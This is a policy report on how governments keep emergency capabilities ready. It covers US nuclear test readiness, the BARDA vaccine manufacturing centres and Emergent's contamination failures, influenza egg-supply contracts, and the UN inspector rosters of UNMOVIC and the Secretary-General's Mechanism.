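| A fully instrumented test to investigate a complex problem in the stockpile | 24–36 months |
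| A test to develop a new capability | Up to 60 months |

When the United States was testing regularly, preparing a test that would produce technical data normally took about 18 months. The task force's figure of 6 to 10 months is shorter only because a test done for political reasons needs to produce hardly any data. Even for such a test, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty requires 200 days' notice, which is more than six months.

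The task force also assumed that the president had declared a national emergency or something similar, that the government had waived any health, safety and environmental rules in the way, and that extra money would be available as needed. In 2011, the department told Congress that its estimates had "stabilized or even improved since 2009" because the assumptions had changed, not because equipment or preparations had improved. The waivers probably account for much of the difference. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 National Academies study, which found that complying with the rules affects the restart time more than restoring equipment or meeting the technical requirements. An emergency order would do little to speed up rebuilding a research field, because most of the delay comes from recruiting and training people.

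The official deadline for preparing a nuclear test has the same upper limit as under Clinton, 36 months, but it now applies to a simpler test. NNSA used to plan for a test that would meet all the technical requirements of 1993. In a 2022 memorandum, the Biden administration expected NNSA to be able to test an existing weapon within 36 months, with limited measuring instruments, assuming that the government could overcome the legal barriers.

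Maintaining the test site cannot preserve the conditions around it. Greater Las Vegas grew from 25,000 people in 1951 to 700,000 in 1992 and 2.7 million in 2020, according to Steeves. He thinks southern Nevada is now very unlikely to host anything beyond a very small test, though it remains the only place in the country with the facilities.

### Checking a capability without using it

Conducting a test would be the surest way to find out whether the United States could test within 36 months, but it would end the moratorium. The department acknowledged in 2011 that even if it trained replacements for its key staff, it could not fully evaluate their competence.

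NNSA can rehearse parts of a nuclear test. In July 2006, it carried out a subcritical experiment called Unicorn in a vertical arrangement, which was closer to a real test than any earlier subcritical experiment. The experiment revealed many problems. Finding them was useful, but it also suggests that the parts nobody has rehearsed have problems too.

The hardest thing to check may be whether all the specialist groups can work together. Steeves lists 15 specialised areas that a test requires, from designing the device to keeping radioactive gas underground. Each group can maintain its own skills through its daily work without practising with all the others. He quotes a Sandia scientist who compares this to an athlete training a fifth of the necessary skills and expecting to perform fully in the match. The chair of the panel that reviews plans for containing radioactive gas told him that expertise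 in producing and evaluating such plans would soon be almost gone.

A research core is easier to inspect than nuclear test readiness, because it publishes papers and answers officials' questions, so a funder can judge the quality of its work. But the funder is paying mainly for the core's ability to grow, for instance by training thirty newcomers at once. The funder could test this ability cheaply by asking the core to take on a few trainees every year. If the core never trains anyone, the funder can't tell whether it could grow.

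### The testing debate since October 2025

In late October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of War doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that the Department of Energy already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests, and his officials' later statements did not settle which. The 36-month timeline starts with a president's order, and it was unclear whether he had given one.

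In Michigan Public's *Trump says he wants to resume nuclear testing*, Corey Hinderstein, a deputy administrator of NNSA from 2021 to 2024, estimated that a basic demonstration could take place in about 18 months and that a test with scientifically useful results would probably take years. Her figure for a basic test is about twice the task force's 2010 figure. Her estimate is unofficial, and the government's latest public figure appears to be the 36 months in the 2022 memorandum.

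In 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Defense Daily's *State Department Arms Control Chief*. In May that year, Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the heads of the weapons laboratories had again certified the stockpile as reliable without explosive testing. He added that the president might have other reasons to test, according to the Russian state agency TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*.

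On 30 September, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Workers had prepared a large cavity about 300 metres down and lowered the explosives into it, which probably gave them practice in some of the skills needed for a nuclear test. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* noted afterwards that the US government had still not said clearly whether nuclear explosions would resume.

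NNSA does not know what its scientific workforce will need. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a 20-year plan for the agency's science and engineering. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026) reports that NNSA ranked 46 investments in facilities but never fully assessed the workforce. The sites had estimated that they would need another $1.2bn a year for staff, which was more than NNSA had expected to spend on additional staff, equipment and buildings combined. Officials considered the estimates unreliable. The laboratories had interpreted the question differently, and some had counted staff under another heading. NNSA had no plans to finish the analysis until GAO recommended it.

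GAO examined stockpile stewardship as a whole, which employs far more people than testing would need. But NNSA relies on that workforce for its readiness to test, so it can hardly know what the core needed for testing costs or whether that core is large enough. The agency's contractors employ about 59,000 people, so losing a core of a few hundred might barely change the total.

### Whether readiness is worth buying

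Supporters treat readiness as insurance in case an ageing warhead develops a serious fault or a rival starts testing, because a country that had let the capability go would need years to respond. Steeves argues that being ready to test is different from testing, just as keeping nuclear missiles is different from firing them. Senator Deb Fischer, who chairs the subcommittee on strategic forces, trusts the laboratories' models but thinks it is "always good to be ready", as Defense Daily reported in *Sen. Fischer Says 'Listen To The Scientists'*. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation told Michigan Public that a test was unnecessary at present but that compelling reasons could arise within months or years.

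The United States has good reasons not to test, but they don't show that the ability to test is worthless. The usual argument is that it has little to gain. It has carried out more than a thousand tests, against 45 by China, and has better computer models, so its rivals would learn more from a new round. One expert puts the cost of a test at roughly $140m, and Don Haynes, a Los Alamos weapons scientist, said that no question about the weapons justified the expense and effort.

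A stronger objection is that preparing to test may lead other countries to prepare too. Kimball notes that foreign governments could easily detect preparations for a large test, and that Russia's deputy foreign minister suggested in October 2023 that such preparations might already be under way in Nevada. When NNSA set off chemical explosives there later that month, a senior Russian legislator called for an international assessment of whether the experiment complied with the test-ban treaty. NNSA invited Kimball and 12 other outside experts to the site partly to counter such suspicions.

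American officials draw similar conclusions about China. The Defense Department has reported that China may be preparing to operate its test site year-round. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that in 2026 Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw argued that suspected secret Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume testing. Each side can therefore cite the other's readiness as a reason to increase its own.

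The balance of these arguments depends on the restart time. A 36-month capability that relies mainly on experiments NNSA would do anyway costs little extra and worries rivals less. Cutting the time to six months would require spending money solely for readiness, and the department considered such a short deadline most useful to a president who wanted to test for policy reasons. The shorter deadline would also leave less time to persuade the president not to test.

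Most research on catastrophic risks does not alarm other countries the way readiness to resume nuclear testing can. A dozen American arms control specialists are unlikely to worry anyone in Moscow, and their contacts there may even reassure Russian officials. A laboratory that keeps dangerous pathogens so that it can respond to a future pandemic is closer to the nuclear case, because outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from a weapons programme.

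## American vaccine factories kept for emergencies

In 2009, a new H1N1 influenza virus spread through the United States before most people could get a vaccine. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decided the country needed to make vaccines faster, and in 2012 it signed contracts for three factories that could switch to emergency production. It called them Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. Emergent, a company with experience in biodefence, ran one in Baltimore, the drug company Novartis ran another in North Carolina, and the Texas A&M University System ran the third. When COVID-19 arrived, only Emergent and Texas A&M were still in the programme, and neither could reliably make vaccine at the scale the country needed.

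HHS had spent about $400m on buildings, equipment and training programmes, but very little on work for the staff to do. A foundation could make the same mistake by endowing an institute and then leaving its researchers without projects.

### What the government paid for

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of HHS that funds drugs and vaccines for emergencies, managed the contracts. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2014) sets out their terms. Each centre had to be able to make 50 million doses of pandemic influenza vaccine within four months of receiving the virus strain, with the first doses ready within 12 weeks. A base period of four and a half to eight years covered design, construction and testing, and the contractors paid about a third of the cost. BARDA could then renew each contract a year at a time, up to 25 years in total.

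In the renewal years, BARDA could place paid task orders for emergency vaccine or worker training. It could also order "core services". These helped smaller companies develop products against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, for instance by making small batches for clinical trials. Each centre had to keep its core services available to HHS for six months of every renewal year, and HHS owed it a readiness payment for any of those months that went unused. The centre could make commercial products at other times, as long as it gave up the space in a pandemic. HHS's fact sheet on the Emergent contract, *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012), also lists "warm base maintenance" as something BARDA could order.

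In these contracts, a warm base meant a facility ready to make vaccine quickly once the contractor had built and commissioned it. The emphasis was on the building rather than the team. BARDA officials thought each centre might need to make one lot of influenza vaccine a year to keep its licence, which would give the staff little practice.

In early 2014, construction was nearly a year ahead of schedule. People in the industry already doubted that enough developers would want the core services, or that BARDA could pay for them. BARDA officials replied that they expected more demand than the centres could meet and enough funding for task orders in 2014 and 2015.

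### Seven per cent of capacity

Nine years later, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) showed that the doubters had been right. Its figures, in millions of dollars, run from 2012 to 2021:

| Centre | Government spending on facilities and set-up | Contractor's share | Task orders before COVID-19 | Task orders during COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 136.7 | 62.0 | 32.1 | 506.4 |
| Novartis, later CSL Seqirus | 89.6 | 30.9 | 0 | 0 |
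| Texas A&M | 176.7 | 112.0 | 1.1 | 272.4 |
| Total | 403.0 | 204.9 | 33.2 | 778.8 |

BARDA placed only six task orders before the pandemic, mostly for small batches of experimental products such as Ebola and Zika vaccines. In 2018, a team from BARDA and the Defense Department reviewed the centres and found that two were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. A similar Defense Department factory was using about 38%, which the reviewers also considered far too low. CSL Seqirus, which had taken over the North Carolina site, left the programme that year by agreement with BARDA.

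BARDA's task orders averaged about $4m a year for the whole programme. Officials from BARDA and one of the centres told GAO that keeping a single facility ready costs $30m to $60m a year. At that rate, three centres would have needed $90m to $180m a year, and within two to five years their upkeep would have cost the government as much as building them. The officials had an interest in giving a high estimate, but even if the true cost was half their lowest figure, BARDA's orders covered less than a tenth of it, and outside customers were not making up the difference.

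GAO distinguishes between a factory's capacity, meaning its buildings and equipment, and its capability, meaning the skilled workers, materials and quality-control systems needed to make a product reliably, in large enough amounts and to a high enough standard. The centres had the capacity but never fully developed the capability.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects manufacturers to validate new production lines over many rounds and to maintain quality at high volumes. Without regular orders, the centres could not hire enough experienced workers or test their equipment thoroughly. The clinical-trial batches gave them some practice, but BARDA officials said this did not necessarily carry over to commercial production. Related work has helped to preserve nuclear-testing skills in Nevada, but the vaccine centres did too little of it to maintain their production skills.

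A research field that a funder cuts back starts from a better position than the centres did, because its people have already done the work at full scale. The centres' experience is more relevant to a core built from nothing, or to one that has gone so long without real projects that the people who worked on them have left.

### Why the factories stood idle

BARDA had counted on other companies to give the centres much of their work, but few came. Officials from two of the centres said that manufacturers feared losing their place on the production line when the government needed it. BARDA pointed out that the Defense Production Act lets the government put its own medical orders first at any company. But a manufacturer at one of the centres would be renting space in a building designed to fill government orders in an emergency.

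Manufacturers also worried that the centres had no record of making FDA-approved products. An inexperienced factory is more likely to cause delays, which can wipe out the profit on a new drug. The centres needed customers to gain experience, but their inexperience put customers off. BARDA could have helped them gain it by placing regular orders itself, but it said it lacked the money. It sought funding from Congress to sustain the centres, but HHS's budgets for fiscal 2018 to 2020 did not include any.

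BARDA also had a reason not to find out whether the centres were ready, because officially declaring a centre ready to provide core services would have obliged it under the contracts to start paying sustainment fees. BARDA officials told GAO that they avoided making these declarations because they didn't have the money, even though this damaged relations with the centres. Any funder that promises extra money once a core reaches a certain standard will be tempted to do the same when its budget is short.

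Idle centres were also harder to inspect. BARDA's audits and visits depended heavily on whether a centre had a product to make, and its officials said it was difficult to judge a factory's abilities without one. BARDA was also losing its own knowledge of the programme while the factories were idle, because turnover among its contracting officers was high and new ones had to learn each contract afresh. Some centres complained that its guidance was inconsistent.

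### Emergent's Baltimore plant in the pandemic

In 2020 and 2021, BARDA committed more than $750m to reserve capacity at Emergent and Texas A&M. These payments kept the production lines free for vaccine developers, who paid separately for the manufacturing. Emergent's reservation fees came to more than $27m a month, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Just over five weeks of those fees equalled BARDA's total spending on task orders at all three centres before the pandemic. The contract entitled Emergent to the fees even in months when it made nothing, and its chief financial officer told investors that the reservation involved "minimal costs".

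Emergent agreed to make two vaccines in Baltimore, one for AstraZeneca and one for Johnson & Johnson. BARDA awarded the main contract on 24 May 2020, and Emergent began the first commercial batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July, so it had about two months to turn a development plant into a commercial factory. In reports to HHS that summer, Emergent acknowledged that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience.

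The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported in *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) that Emergent had to abandon or reject seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in October and November 2020 because of microbial contamination. Specialists sent by AstraZeneca concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In December, Johnson & Johnson lost about 30 million doses to contamination and equipment failure. In March 2021, it found that a batch of its vaccine contained material from AstraZeneca's. The government permanently ended AstraZeneca production at the plant in April and stopped Johnson & Johnson production until the summer.

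By May 2022, the count of destroyed or condemned doses had reached almost 400 million. In August, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported another 135 million in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

| What happened to the doses | Millions |
|---|---|
| Rejected or abandoned in late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 |
| Expired in quarantine | 60 |
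| Rejected or abandoned after production restarted in August 2021 | 90 |
| Declared unusable in August 2022 | 135 |
| Total lost | 525 |
| Cleared by the FDA | 180 |

About a quarter of these doses were therefore usable, and some of them went to other countries as donations. Emergent received $330m before HHS ended its contract in November 2021, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, although GAO puts the spending at $506m. By BARDA's estimate of the yearly cost, even $330m could have kept one centre ready for five and a half to eleven years.

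### Idleness or bad management

BARDA says the centres failed because they had too little work. Emergent gave the FDA a similar explanation, writing that a "sudden scale-up" had strained the plant as it "operated at full capacity for the first time". Both had an interest in giving these explanations, since BARDA wanted money for a successor programme and Emergent wanted to keep its customers.

House investigators found plenty of evidence against Emergent's managers. In June 2020, the executive in charge of manufacturing wrote privately that he had warned senior colleagues about the company's quality systems "for a few years". The following month he assured AstraZeneca that the Baltimore plant had the right systems and a capable workforce. Just before an FDA visit in February 2021, employees removed tags marking vaccine containers as having possible quality problems, then put them back that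 evening. A Johnson & Johnson representative later said that Emergent's failure went beyond manufacturing, because the company had withheld information. The investigators were Democratic staff examining a contract that the Trump administration had awarded, but they relied largely on the companies' own emails.

Practice did not solve the problem either. After the pause in 2021, Emergent made 15 more batches of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, all of them unusable. Regulators from the European Union, Canada and South Africa audited the plant in early 2022, and all found that it did not meet their standards. Inexperience was probably not the whole explanation, because a year of production and outside help should have improved the results.

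The government also made poor decisions. BARDA awarded the contract a month after it and the FDA had both found serious deficiencies at the plant in April 2020. The government then recommended Emergent to both vaccine developers, so the plant made two similar viral products in one building, where one could contaminate the other. Peter Marks, a senior FDA official, admitted that the agency had wrongly assumed Emergent's experience developing the only licensed anthrax vaccine in the United States would be enough.

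Texas A&M is a rough comparison because it had even less work than Emergent before the pandemic. BARDA's auditors found inconsistent records and departures from procedure at Texas A&M's main subcontractor, but GAO does not report any mass contamination there. Lack of work probably explains why neither centre was ready in 2020. Bad management seems a better explanation for why Emergent lost so many doses and hid some of its problems. The two causes may be connected, because a company with poor quality systems would have had trouble attracting customers, and regular customers would have exposed those problems sooner.

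### Seasonal vaccine and year-round eggs

The government also prepared for an influenza pandemic by paying companies that already made influenza vaccine every year. Most of them grew the virus in chicken eggs. In 2004, HHS gave Aventis Pasteur (later Sanofi Pasteur) a contract worth almost $10m to move towards a year-round egg supply and stockpile other materials, as Infection Control Today reported. The contract also paid for backup egg suppliers and spare flocks in case disease struck the hens.

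HHS's *BARDA Funds Year-Round Egg Supply for Pandemic Flu Vaccine* (2010) announced a three-year, $57m renewal of Sanofi's egg supply contract. Sanofi kept enough hens to run its factory at full capacity at any time of year, according to Fierce Pharma's *HHS awards Sanofi Pasteur 3-year, $56.94M egg supply contract*. The contract cost about $19m a year, less than BARDA's lowest estimate for keeping one of the 2012 centres ready. Sanofi's sales of seasonal vaccine presumably covered most of the cost of its staff and quality control, so the government had to pay only for what the company would not otherwise have bought.

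Manufacturers could make vaccine against possible pandemic strains only during the three months a year when they were not making seasonal vaccine. In 2007, CIDRAP News reported that HHS was also paying Sanofi and another company to renovate their plants so they could make it all year. The contracts required two years of "warm base operations" after the renovations, with an option for three more.

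In December 2019, HHS signed a six-year, $226m contract with Sanofi to expand production of a vaccine made without eggs, and expected the company's emergency capacity to reach nearly 100 million doses (American Hospital Association, 2019). Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS invests $226M in pandemic flu shot* adds that this would double Sanofi's capacity and give HHS access to it for up to 25 years. The government paid about $4.50 per dose of added capacity, compared with about $2.70 per dose of planned capacity at the 2012 centres, though the comparison is rough because the contracts covered different services. Sanofi's capacity was more expensive, but it came with people who knew how to use it, because the company already had a licence for its vaccine and sold it every winter.

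The egg supply has a mixed record. The only influenza pandemic since the first contract came in 2009, and the vaccine arrived too late for many people despite the year-round eggs. A steady supply of eggs cannot make the virus grow faster in them. Eggs also carry risks of their own:

- An American pandemic vaccine would need 900,000 eggs a day for six to nine months, BARDA's then director, Rick Bright, said in Feed Strategy. The government keeps the locations of its flocks secret.
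- Bird flu could kill the hens just when the country needed a vaccine against it, as Bright told CBS News.
- The virus can change as it adapts to growing in eggs, so the vaccine may match the circulating strain less well, according to written answers that HHS gave the U.S. House of Representatives (2019).

Relying on commercial production also ties the government to the technology that manufacturers already use. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease specialist, told CBS News that vaccines grown in cells were better but that the influence of manufacturers using eggs held them back. A research core funded by related contracts faces a similar risk, because its skills may shift towards what its clients want.

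The government has still been able to draw on companies that produce vaccine regularly. In 2024, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which oversees BARDA, used existing agreements with CSL Seqirus, Sanofi and GSK to prepare more H5 bird flu vaccine, and paid Sanofi to maintain its egg supply. CSL Seqirus had left the 2012 programme without receiving a task order, but it kept its skills because it had its own seasonal vaccine business. BARDA also gave it $30.1m to produce and test an avian flu vaccine, according to Fierce Pharma's *CSL Seqirus scores $30M government contract*.

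### BioMaP and the influenza contracts of 2026

HHS announced in 2022 that it was closing the programme and replacing it with the National Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Partnership, or BioMaP. BARDA wanted the partnership to be able to make enough vaccine for all Americans within 130 days of identifying a threat, and for the world within 200. It planned to bring manufacturers, universities and other organisations into a consortium and to use more flexible contracts than the usual federal ones. Its officials hoped to attract large manufacturers whose commercial work would keep their staff in practice, so they would need less regular government funding.

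This plan responded to the main failure of the 2012 centres, but BioMaP had no dedicated funding or formal budget when GAO reviewed it in early 2023. BARDA had about half the contracting staff it needed, and only 13 of its roughly 80 contracting officers were authorized to manage the flexible contracts. Officials at one of the old centres warned that without regular orders, BioMaP would exist mainly on paper. Manufacturers still feared that the government would take over their production lines in an emergency. They also had financial reasons to be cautious. Former HHS official Nicole Lurie said in KFF Health News' *The Chicken and Egg Problem of Fighting Another Flu Pandemic* that most companies that made vaccines for Ebola, Zika or COVID-19 lost a lot of money.

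BARDA's influenza programme has gone further towards relying on regular production. On 17 August 2026, BARDA invited manufacturers to bid for new contracts, with proposals due by 30 October. Its *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2026) estimates that protecting the whole population would take 660 million doses, at two per person. That is more than four times what the three centres were meant to deliver in their first four months. The programme relies on manufacturers that already hold FDA vaccine licences, and BARDA wants a continuous warm base that is "not solely" maintained by the government.

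Bidders must list their validated production lines and say how many doses each could make in 180 days and whether BARDA could use it in an emergency. They must also say whether their vial-filling lines are used for other commercial products. BARDA can order anything from research batches to commercial-scale lots, which would give manufacturers' staff practice with pandemic strains. It can also pay for access to filling lines or for disruption to commercial products, which partly addresses the fear that kept customers away from the 2012 centres.

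The new contracts would last five years, with an option for five more. BARDA guarantees each manufacturer only $50,000 over that period, so how much practice they get will again depend on how many orders BARDA can afford.

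## United Nations weapons inspectors on call

The vaccine centres were never ready because their staff had too little real work. United Nations weapons inspectors for Iraq faced a similar problem, since they could not enter the country for almost three years. The UN kept a small permanent staff in New York and trained a reserve corps of specialists who stayed in their ordinary jobs. When Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, about 100 arrived in little more than a month.

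The Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999, a year after inspections by its predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had stopped. UNMOVIC had to verify that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons and no missiles able to fly more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear weapons. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, a small share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the commission, and its staff were UN employees, unlike UNSCOM's. UNMOVIC had to do much of the recruitment and training that governments had previously done.

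### Training inspectors for a closed country

In UNMOVIC's *Third quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000), the commission's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, reported 43 professional staff at its New York headquarters and only 23 people on the roster of inspectors. By the middle of 2001, after four courses, each a month long, the roster had grown to 178.

| Date | Professional staff in New York | Trained experts on the roster |
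|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 43 | 23 |
| November 2001 | 46 | 180 |
| May 2002 | 58 | 230 |
| November 2002 | 73 | 267 |
| February 2003 | 75 | 355 |

These are UNMOVIC's own figures, except for the last roster total, which the IAEA published.

Governments nominated candidates and lent premises for the courses, and some lecturers worked without a fee. Participants learned about UNMOVIC's legal powers and Iraq's past weapons programmes, trained in their own discipline, and studied Iraq's history, religion and culture. UNMOVIC's *Ninth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) says that more than 80 people on the roster had taken specialised courses since April 2001, and that headquarters staff were training to lead inspections. In September 2002, China hosted a two-week practical course for 15 chemical experts.

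While they waited, the staff in New York went through UNSCOM's files to list the questions it had left open. This took a long time because many of them had to learn about UNSCOM's work from the documents. They also studied satellite images and designed the forms on which Iraq would declare its equipment. From May 2002, they also had to check about 2,000 suspended export contracts for goods that Iraq might use in weapons.

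The clearest figures for the commission's cost come from after the war, when The Washington Times (2005) put its spending at $1m a month. The headquarters had 51 professionals at one point in those years, which works out at about $235,000 a year for each, including overheads. It was close to that size in early 2002, so the cost before the war was probably similar. At the same rate, employing the 267 people on the November 2002 roster full time would have added more than $60m a year.

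### From resolution to inspection

On 16 September 2002, Iraq agreed to let the inspectors return. On 8 November, the Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave them stronger powers and 45 days to begin. According to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002), the first eleven inspectors, all from the New York staff, arrived on 25 November and planned their first inspection for 27 November, 19 days after the resolution. The roster was to supply the groups that followed. By late December, 99 UNMOVIC experts were in Iraq (UN News, 2002), almost exactly the number the commission had planned for. If the other 88 came from the roster, UNMOVIC had called up about a third of it in a month.

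The commission had some warning. In May, while talks were under way, it started filling headquarters posts it had left empty, and its professional staff grew from 46 to 73 in the year before the return. But it could hardly have trained the inspectors in the time available, since it had needed about 18 months from its creation to assemble its first 178. If the Security Council had started from nothing in September 2002 and moved at the same pace, the inspectors would have been ready around March 2004, a year after the war began. Urgency might have shortened this, though probably not to two months.

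The permanent staff also proved useful in December, when Iraq handed over a declaration of more than 12,000 pages about its weapons. Blix gave the Security Council an assessment twelve days later. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the declaration contained little new about banned weapons, and the biological part was essentially a rearranged version of one from September 1997. Newly recruited scientists would have struggled to see this so quickly because they would not have known the older documents.

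By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives a final count of 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to UN inspectors. The commission concluded that Iraq's new Al Samoud 2 missile could exceed the permitted range and ordered the missiles destroyed. Inspectors also found some empty chemical munitions and began destroying about 50 litres of mustard agent, a chemical weapon, which UNSCOM had sealed in 1998.

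Blix told the Security Council in June 2003 that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. He added that Iraq had still not accounted for many items, but that this did not prove the items existed (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). The inspectors' findings had not prevented the invasion, and by 2005 American forces had not found any such weapons either. A standing inspectorate might have resolved more of the open questions, but extra inspectors would not have removed the main obstacles, which were missing Iraqi documents and scientists who refused to speak without a witness or a tape recorder.

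### How UNMOVIC lost its reserve

The UN withdrew its inspectors in March 2003, and the Security Council left open whether they would return. The reserve survived at first, with essential equipment in storage in Cyprus and most people on the roster saying they were still available, according to UN News' *Iraq*. Then expert staff began to resign from headquarters. The commissioners who advised Blix's successor warned that such people, "once dispersed, were difficult to reassemble at short notice", according to a later UN News report, also titled *Iraq*.

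The Security Council could not agree what to do with the commission. One point of dispute was whether to preserve the inspectors' experience, for instance through a roster, according to Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. UNMOVIC kept reporting every quarter "without any substantial functions". According to an article reposted by the Global Policy Forum, by 2007 it had two local employees in Iraq, who maintained the office equipment, and was still spending $10m a year of Iraqi oil money. At $10m to $12m a year, the commission cost more than $40m between the withdrawal and its closure.

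The UN Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007, with Russia abstaining, and gave the remaining funds to Iraq. One week earlier, UNMOVIC had finished a course in Qatar on petrochemical technology for experts on its roster, as its acting head told the Council. The roster then had 350 experts from more than 50 countries. In its final report, UNMOVIC asked the world to find practical ways to preserve their expertise, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The main terms of the resolution that ended the mandate, as Security Council Report lists them, did not provide for this.

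There was a case for closing the commission, because Iraq was paying for inspections that nobody expected to resume. But the commission's leadership had pointed out to the Council, in a statement published by the Acronym Institute, that no other international organisation had trained inspectors for biological weapons or missiles. An article in World Politics Review proposed a small standing cell that could quickly form a larger team, for less than $10m a year. The Council was already spending about that much on UNMOVIC while inspections were suspended, so the cell need not have cost more, but it would have needed a funder other than Iraq and a mandate covering more than one country.

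UNMOVIC left behind a 1,160-page public history of Iraq's weapons programmes and a large archive. The Council ordered strict control of the archive because it contained sensitive technical details and information that governments had supplied in confidence, according to UN News' *Iraq*. Some employees stayed on for three months to organise it. Security Council Report's *October 2007 Monthly Forecast* still listed preserving the commission's expertise as an open question. The roster still existed, but the UN no longer had an office that could train the people on it or call them up.

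### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The UN has another reserve, for investigating the use of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. The General Assembly established it in 1987 as the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Any UN member state can ask for an investigation if it presents sufficiently convincing evidence of an attack. The Secretary-General decides whether to start one, without needing the Security Council's approval. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) runs the mechanism, which has no standing investigators. According to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, member states nominate experts and laboratories, and the Secretary-General draws on them when needed.

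The Secretary-General used it in March 2013, after the Syrian government asked him to investigate a reported chemical attack near Aleppo. He chose Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had inspected Iraqi weapons sites for UNSCOM, to lead the mission. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the World Health Organization supplied the specialists. The team waited almost five months while the UN and Syria argued over where it could go, and reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta, and the team collected samples there within days. Negotiating access with Syria delayed the mission far longer than recruiting the team did.

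Recruitment was easier because the OPCW employs chemical weapons inspectors permanently. No organisation does the same for biological weapons, so an investigation of a biological attack would depend much more on the roster. The mechanism has apparently never carried out such an investigation.

The roster had 660 qualified experts, 131 expert consultants and 97 laboratories in December 2025, according to the January issue of UNODA's newsletter, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). The July issue (2026) gives figures of 649, 139 and 102. The small fall in experts may only reflect corrections to the records, since UNODA asked everyone in April to update their details. The number of people who would come if called would be a better measure of the reserve. UNODA tests this every year with a call-out exercise, most recently in September 2025, and offers each member state the results for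 its own nominees.

UNMOVIC put its inspectors through a basic course before placing them on the roster. UNODA starts with people whom governments have nominated and trains some of them afterwards. In the year to July 2026, apart from a refresher for people who had trained more than five years earlier, it offered these courses:

| Course | Dates | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in the field, Thailand | October 2025 | 12 |
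| Managing a biological crime scene, Italy | November 2025 | 15 |
| Sampling and transporting dangerous substances, Germany | November 2025 | 15 |
| Safety in the field, Thailand | May 2026 | 11 |
| Transporting dangerous substances, online | May 2026 | 15 |
| Basic training, South Africa | July 2026 | 16 |

This makes 84 places a year for about 650 experts, so an expert would get one about every eight years on average. The certificate for transporting infectious samples lasts only two years. Some experts attend more than one course, and governments offer their own training, so the average is a poor guide to how often any one person trains. But UNODA could probably assemble a well-trained team only from a small part of its list.

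UNODA depends on donors for this work. In January 2026, it warned that funding had become "less predictable" and might limit the year's activities. The British government provided another $847,500 in March, and the courses continued. Canada helped pay for the refresher and every course in the table, which leaves the programme vulnerable to Canadian budget cuts.

UNODA has recently done more to prepare for a biological investigation. It scheduled a pilot simulation exercise in Brindisi, Italy, for 30 November to 4 December 2026. In separate exercises, Germany's Robert Koch Institute sends laboratories test samples of toxins, bacteria and viruses. Spiez Laboratory's *10th UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop 2025* (2025) points out that laboratories need consistently reliable methods because a court may want their results as evidence years after a mission. The practical agreements are less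 advanced. A workshop in Germany drafted a template for technical arrangements between a laboratory and the UN only in September 2025. Experts would also have to decide early in a real outbreak whether the disease was natural. UNODA discussed this problem with health officials in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026.

### What a reserve depends on

Both reserves cost the UN little because universities, hospitals, armies and companies pay the members' salaries. The UN pays only for an office, training, and the members' time when it calls them up. The low cost makes it tempting to keep the list and cut spending on everything else.

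A roster is of little use without a permanent office whose staff keep the specialised knowledge that no other employer pays anyone to keep. In November 2002, UNMOVIC had one professional in New York for every four people on its roster. UNODA names five people as its team for the mechanism, one of whom heads its whole branch for weapons of mass destruction, and they look after about 650 experts as well as the consultants and laboratories. The comparison is a little unfair because UNMOVIC's staff were also studying Iraq in detail and preparing to work there, which was why they could judge its declaration in twelve days.

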